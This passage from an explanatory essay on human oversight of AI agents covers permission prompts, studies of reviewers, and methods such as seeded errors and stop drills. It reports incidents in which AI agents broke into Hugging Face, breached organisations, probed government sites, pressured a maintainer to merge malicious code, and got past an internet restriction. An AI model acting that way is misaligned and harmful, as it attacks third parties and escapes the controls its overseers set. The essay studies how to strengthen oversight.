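Auto mode also misses some actions that go beyond what users wanted. In an earlier test on 52 real examples, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work may not mean that it can delete the history. The user is the best person to ask, because only they know what they meant.

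Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most non-enterprise plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The user is now asked mainly after the check blocks something. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Approval by habit or a better way to supervise

People who approve nearly everything may have stopped reading, or they may have sensibly switched from checking each step to watching for signs that the work is going wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents gives some support to the second explanation. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often but also interrupt more. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*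 (2026), reports that interruptions rise from 5% of turns to around 9%.

The rise in interruptions is small in absolute terms, and experienced users may differ from people who stopped using the product. According to the study, Claude Code's default settings also required manual approval, so some users may have changed them to suit a preference they already had.

Why people interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting therefore seems to be mainly a way to get the right result. It may work well for that, since an agent that misunderstands a task usually takes a while to finish the wrong one. It may work less well for preventing damage,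 since a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone has time to stop it.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards. If these developers had deliberately moved their attention from routine steps to risky ones, they should have compensated for the extra autonomy with closer checks or stronger safeguards.

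Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%). Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often did this, compared with 43% of those who did not know of one. Knowing about such problems probably did not make developers careless, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they could not adjust for everything.

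These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and some may have skipped close review because the action was harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. The move to interrupting looks reasonable for keeping an agent on task, but habit better explains why people approve dangerous commands.

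### Experiments with people who check agents

Ordinary users do better when prompts are easy to understand and problems are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language.

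People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and let 94% of the necessary ones through. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting. These rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

The rules failed mostly because people put off the decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. So fewer prompts do not automatically make people more careful. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. Users might also be happy to allow some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

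Finished work can be harder to check than a single action. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%).

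Participants did not realise how much they had missed. In 79% of the failures with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Those who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, but they may also have spent some of it fixing the defect.

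In two other tasks, the checks failed visibly. Participants fixed a hidden defect half the time (12 of 24) when it came in the next task, but only one time in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group is small, but the result suggests that a visible failure makes people more alert only briefly.

Better screens may save people time without helping them catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) worked with an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Its log was long and repetitive, so they designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judged answers with each version, and half the answers were wrong.

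Accuracy rose from 73% with the old screen to 77% with the new one. But judging by the reported figures, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either screen, and accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old screen and none with the new one. When people missed an error, their average confidence that the answer was correct was 3.6 out of seven with the old screen and 4.8 with the new one. This may be because the new screen put green ticks next to requirements the agent had assessed as met, even when they weren't.

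| Study | What people had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in finished code | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Wrong answers, with the agent's log | 54% |
| Yan | Unrequested actions described in plain language | 59.6% |

The studies' participants and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the lowest figure comes from the study in which targets were rarest. This fits the earlier finding that people miss rare targets more often. Harmful actions by a good agent are probably rarer than the targets in any of these experiments.

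### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents do not just give people a hard job but also make them less able to do it. Their argument extends Bainbridge's, and it has four steps:

- Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, and people cannot reliably catch its mistakes from the final output. Someone therefore has to supervise it while it works.
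- This requires attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and knowledge of the task.
- Agents wear these abilities down. They produce more text than anyone can read, ask for approval again and again, and do the work through which people would otherwise keep their skills.
- Developers may then train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and oversight will get worse again.

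The first two steps are fairly convincing, although a sandbox or the ability to undo an action can reduce the need for live supervision. The third combines a claim about attention within a session with one about skill over months or years. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, which supports the claim about attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding, even though most said that agents reduced their workload.

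There is much less evidence about long-term skill. Studies of colonoscopy had conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill after using AI, and Mitchell and colleagues describe some of the evidence on language models as initial. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people missed, although frequent users should have missed more if using agents made people worse overseers. Programming skill did make a difference, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%. But the study had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect of experience with agents, and people who use agents a lot may have started out more skilled.

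Participants also improved, fixing 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. The study had no group without this feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. But the result shows that people do not necessarily get worse at overseeing an agent as they do it, at least over one session.

The fourth step is a prediction about how training might go wrong, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential loop. They report no experiment in which it happened. Some indirect evidence supports the worry that an agent's own words can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. When the check could read the agent's messages and the results from its tools, it was worse at catching unwanted actions. People might be misled in the same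 way, but this test did not include human reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn. These are good reasons not to rely on adaptation, but they do not show that it will fail. The paper makes a strong case that many agents are badly designed for oversight, and a weaker case that using agents steadily erodes people's ability to supervise them.

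### How long it took to notice in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

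METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. A person who spent ten seconds on each message or file would need more than 190 hours to look through them all. Anyone who had to read or approve each step would have fallen far behind.

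Other incidents also came to light late. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. A company may know about an incident for some time before disclosing it, so disclosure dates give only an upper limit on how long detection took.

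People did better in an incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) summarises AISI's report. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had deliberately switched off some safety filters. Agents attempted one challenge 122 times and took unauthorised actions online in 10 of those attempts. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and pressed a maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer caught the attempt, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

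This is good evidence that a person can stop an agent, even one that is trying to persuade them. It is weaker evidence that people can supervise agents, because the maintainer was responsible for the project, not the agent. Maintainers can read the proposed change, and nothing enters the project until someone accepts it. A user who sees one line of a command while doing other work has these advantages to a lesser degree. AISI noted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable one.

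### Pausing a whole company's training

Companies can also halt training or testing altogether. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training after the Hugging Face attack. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and later said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

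These pauses show that people at the companies could still stop their systems and were willing to accept the consequences. They had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. But a pause works only after someone has noticed a problem, and it cannot undo a break-in that ended a week earlier. The September incident shows that the first pause had not solved the underlying problem. The company decides when to restart, so outsiders have to trust its judgement that the new safeguards are enough.

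### An experiment that could settle it

The critics are right about the most common arrangement, in which a user approves a long series of technical prompts while doing other work. Those who say oversight depends on conditions explain the other cases better. People caught over half of the unrequested actions when they could understand them, and a maintainer who could examine a change rejected it. Defenders can also argue that even a 13.6% hit rate is real oversight if the alternative is no check at all, but that argument is much weaker when an automated check catches 89%.

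A stronger test would randomly assign experienced developers, working on their own projects, to one of four groups. The first would approve each of the agent's actions, the second would watch the agent and interrupt when needed, the third would use an automated check that asks them about doubtful cases, and the fourth would use the same check without human involvement. Researchers would insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous action at most once every few weeks, and record hit rates, false alarms and the time taken to stop the action. With one imitation per person, the study would need about 200 people in each group to reliably distinguish a hit rate of 14% from one of 25%.

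If the automated check prevented as much harm alone as with a person behind it, the critics would be right that the person adds only reassurance. If people who watched and interrupted stopped most of the dangerous actions in time, experienced users' habits would look sensible and the defenders' case would be much stronger. To also test Mitchell and colleagues' claim, the study would have to run for at least six months, measure how well the same people find errors at the start and the end, and include a comparison group that works without agents.

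## How oversight can be tested and improved

A factory tests its pressure relief valves and replaces any that open too late. An organisation can do much the same with its overseers, because it can measure their hit rates, false-alarm rates and response times. The main difficulty is that real errors are rare and often stay hidden, so the organisation has to insert some errors deliberately.

### Seeded errors

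A seeded error is a known fault that an organisation hides among real cases to see whether the overseer catches it. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends this test to any executive who counts human review as a safeguard. For a clerk who reviews automated refusals of credit, it could work like this:

1. The bank collects realistic faults, such as an income read from the wrong column or a debt that belongs to someone else. Experts who don't review cases themselves confirm that each refusal is wrong.
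2. It builds each fault into a complete file and puts the file in the clerk's queue at a random time. It blocks the outcome, so that nobody receives a letter based on a test.
3. It records whether the clerk rejects the output and how long this takes. It also includes sound cases with agreed answers, to measure false alarms.
4. It tells the clerk the result and keeps the test files out of its real statistics.
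5. It compares the results with a minimum it set beforehand. If the clerks fall below the minimum, the system may not run until the bank has fixed the problem and repeated the test.

The minimum depends on how many errors the bank can accept. Let p again be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the hit rate, and t the largest share of wrong outputs the bank will let through. If clerks correct every error they catch, then

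p × (1 − h) ≤ t, which means h ≥ 1 − t ÷ p

If 1% of the outputs are wrong and the bank will accept 0.2% after review, its clerks must catch at least 80% of the errors. If the error rate rises to 2%, they must catch at least 90%. They must also pass the break-even test, which limits how many correct outputs they may spoil.

### What 25 seeded errors can show

Suppose the clerks catch 20 of 25 seeded errors. The estimated hit rate is 80%, but chance could easily have moved it. Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of

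(h + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(h(1 − h) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

If clerks catch 20 of 25 errors (h = 0.8, n = 25), the 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from 61% to 91%. Clerks with a true catch rate of only 65% would catch 20 or more out of 25 about 8% of the time. The result therefore can't show whether the tested clerks meet the 80% minimum.

| Seeded errors caught | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
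|---|---|---|
| 20 of 25 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

Only the last result has an interval entirely above the minimum. A bank that needs 80% should therefore look for clerks who do clearly better than that, because no practical number of tests will confirm that a clerk just above 80% meets the minimum.

Twenty-five errors are also too few to measure reliably how well the clerks catch each kind of fault. If the bank used five kinds, with five examples of each, all five misses could be of the same kind. The interval for the detection rate on that kind would run from 0% to 43%, so the clerks might miss nearly all such faults despite an overall score of 80%. The test also leaves out faults that nobody thought of seeding. Because seeding makes errors more common, the clerks may do worse on real ones.

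### Threat image projection

Airports have the best-established version of this test. Threat image projection places stored X-ray pictures of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the projected image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set level.

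Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' projection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners detected 79% of these items. Those who were better at spotting projections were also better at spotting the real items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a detection rate of 79% to roughly 85%.

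The scores are useful for comparing screeners only if each screener has seen many projections. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projections per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone's job, which took 214 projections on average. For the same reason, a bank should not discipline a clerk based on only 25 seeded errors.

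Screeners also caught a larger share of projections than of real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that they stop 90% of weapons. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimate that about one projection in six looks artificial. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, for example, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They showed 600 projections, some realistic and some not, to 83 professional screeners and found that the odd angles made threats slightly easier to find. They estimated that without those angles, the airport's miss rate for projections would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

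It is less certain whether projection makes screeners better at finding real threats. There is good reason to expect this, because projection makes targets more common and gives regular feedback, and that combination helped in Wolfe and colleagues' laboratory searches. But the covert tests show only that good screeners do well on both measures. The airport's projection scores rose over the four years, which could mean that screeners improved or that they came to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group without projections and no usable count of false alarms.

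To find out whether projecting fake threats onto X-ray images improves detection, airports could switch projection off in randomly chosen security lanes and run covert tests in every lane. They would need about 950 tests in each group to reliably detect a rise in the detection rate from 79% to 84%. At the rate the airport in the study runs covert tests, that would take more than six years, so several airports would have to cooperate. Covert tests would remain necessary in any case, because a screener who meets threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that no threat was projected onto its image.

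### Stop drills and simulator checks

Seeded errors test judgement, but organisations also need to check that people can halt the system. Pressing a stop button during maintenance shows that the wiring works. A drill also tests whether the person on duty notices the danger, knows which control to use and feels free to use it.

Managers at a trading firm like Knight Capital could test oversight by feeding wildly wrong orders into a copy of the order system at a time the staff do not expect. They would time each step until the copy was disconnected, and count the drill as a failure if an employee had to wait for a manager's permission. They should run some drills at night or when the resident expert is on holiday. Where stopping the system is dangerous, as in an aircraft, the drill should take place in a simulator.

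Surprise matters in a test because people can learn to pass a familiar test without learning the skill. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall and an engine failure in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in the familiar form used in training, but their responses were slower and more varied when the same kind of emergency came unexpectedly.

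A few drills can't establish a high success rate, but even one failed drill can reveal a fault that nobody knew about, such as a disconnected button or an expired password. Staff should respond to every alarm as if it were real, and managers should announce the end of each drill. Otherwise, people may mistake a real emergency for another drill.

### Training with failures

Telling people that a system can fail is less effective than letting them experience a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, later excluding one. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

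All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of them worked with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many they had caught. The others trained with a perfect aid. In the test, the aid worked properly for nine faults, missed two of the next four, and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had experienced misses |
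|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Students who had learned that the alarm could stay silent made far fewer omission errors, but no fewer commission errors. They watched the instruments more closely when no alarm sounded, but checked the system's diagnoses no more than the other students did. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but didn't watch the system more closely when it raised no alarm. A training course therefore needs examples of each way the system can fail.

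Even complete checking would not have prevented every commission error. One in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to disprove it. Adding a second reviewer may not prevent these errors either because, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

The experiment was small and lasted only two days, so it can't show whether the benefit would last for months on a system that almost never fails. But *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) also found that failures affected people's behaviour more than reliable performance did, so occasional seeded errors could serve as a refresher.

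### Manual work and shorter watches

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a similar idea in a flight simulator. For the first 40 minutes, an automatic system monitored the engines, and participants did poorly at catching its failures. Some of them then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures.

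This shows that a short period of manual work can restore attention, at least for a while, but not how much practice a pilot or doctor needs to keep a skill for years. An office could do something similar with little effort by having a clerk decide one file in 20 without ever seeing the system's output. In cognitive forcing, by contrast, the output appears afterwards.

Evidence from both the laboratory and the workplace supports shorter watches. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners became worse at detecting projected threats after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. However, a decline during a watch doesn't prove that shortening it prevents harm, particularly if each change of staff causes confusion.

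### A trial of nudges for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on errors of judgement. It follows up the same team's earlier trial of doctors using ChatGPT.

Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic-light signal and accuracy rating for each case. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families.

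The doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge may recover about half of the loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials had different doctors and used different versions of ChatGPT.

The confidence interval ranges from a trivial benefit to a large one, and the study is a preprint. The doctors worked on written cases, so no patient's outcome was at stake. FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the primary outcome as how often doctors uncritically accepted wrong recommendations. That measure would be closer to a hit rate than the reasoning score is, because doctors could also raise their average score by doing better on cases with correct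 recommendations.

The term "nudge" also understates what the doctors received. The traffic light gave them new evidence from three other models, so the trial partly tested an automatic check. If all four models make the same mistake, the light may be green and fail to warn the doctor. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. A hospital could still try the method, provided that it measures how often the light is wrong.

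### Monitoring many decisions at once

An individual reviewer can miss a decline in a system's accuracy that is obvious across a department. Suppose 50 clerks each review 200 outputs a day, and they reject 60% of the wrong outputs and 0.5% of the correct ones. If the system's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, each clerk goes from about two rejections a day to three, which nobody would notice. The department's daily total rises from about 110 to 169. Chance usually moves that total by only about ten, so a manager who charts it would see the change on the first day.

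This is the systemic layer that Gaube and colleagues describe, and it can also help check fairness between groups. But a chart of rejections depends on reviewers noticing errors, and many in the heart-sound experiment did not. Organisations should therefore also track inputs and later outcomes. In Allegheny County, counting how often each database field contained a zero might have exposed the broken queries.

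Seeded errors make a chart of rejections easier to interpret. If rejections rise while clerks catch the same share of seeded errors and raise no more false alarms, the system has probably got worse or the cases have changed. If rejections fall and clerks catch fewer seeded errors, they are probably checking less. Someone also needs the authority to act on what the chart shows.

### What regulators accept as proof

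The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Article 14, which covers human oversight, doesn't set a minimum share of system errors that an overseer must catch or a maximum time they may take to stop the system.

Technical standards could fill this gap. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted one, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If such a standard accepted a manual, a training record and a working stop button as proof, a provider could be presumed to comply without anyone having measured whether overseers catch errors.

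The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is more specific about individual decisions. It published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful if a person with the authority to change the decision reviews it before it takes effect, considers the relevant information, and understands the system. Every decision needs this review, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Organisations should also record how the person was involved.

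The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes managers who concentrated on job applicants with high automated scores and hardly looked at the rest. One manager was trained to review every score but only glanced at candidates marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automatic. The employer could have found the problem by giving a few strong test applications a false red score.

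In its audit advice, *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, and to test the review process on a sample of decisions. It suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, but only as an option. An organisation can therefore keep all the records the ICO asks for without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss.

### Whether testing changes behaviour

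Overseers who know they are being tested may work harder than usual, so a good result may not reflect their normal performance. This is a serious problem for an announced two-week audit. It matters much less if the organisation keeps inserting deliberate errors at unpredictable times, because testing is then part of normal work. Airport screeners, for example, know that fake threat images are projected into their X-ray scans, and any extra care they take as a result is a benefit.

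In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, among students who had only heard a warning, the share who overlooked a fault the system had missed fell from 80% to 22% after they had experienced one. The organisation should therefore report the results from each person's first seeded error separately, since they are the best guide to how untested people behave. This gives only one result per person, so it works only with many reviewers.

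The organisation can also have experts recheck decisions that its staff approved before they had heard of any test. If those approvals contain many more errors than the seeded tests would predict, the tests are too easy or people behave differently during them. Penalties can also distort the results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores. If a bank did the same, its clerks might start rejecting sound outputs to be safe, so the bank would need to watch the false-alarm rate as closely as the hit rate.

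### When to remove the person or the system

Tests will sometimes show that an overseer adds nothing. If the system's own error rate is already acceptable and reviewers still introduce more errors than they correct, even with better training and evidence, the organisation should stop having them review each output. It should also stop if an automatic check alone prevents as much harm as the check and a reviewer together, as was nearly the case in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands. It could spend the money saved on a better check, and people could still monitor the results, handle appeals and withdraw the system.

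Fully automating a decision, with safeguards, is more honest than keeping a reviewer for show, though the law may limit it. The ICO lets employers choose between real human involvement in every decision and full automation with safeguards. Under the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it.

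In other cases, the organisation has to stop using the system. Suppose 1% of its outputs are wrong and the organisation can accept only 0.05%. If the best reviewers catch 80% of the errors, wrong outputs will still get through 0.2% of the time, four times the limit. The developers could try to cut the system's error rate to 0.25%, which would meet the limit with the same reviewers. If they can't, and no automatic protection brings the errors within the limit, the organisation shouldn't use the system for that task. It should also withdraw a system if its staff do better without it, even if they catch many of its mistakes.
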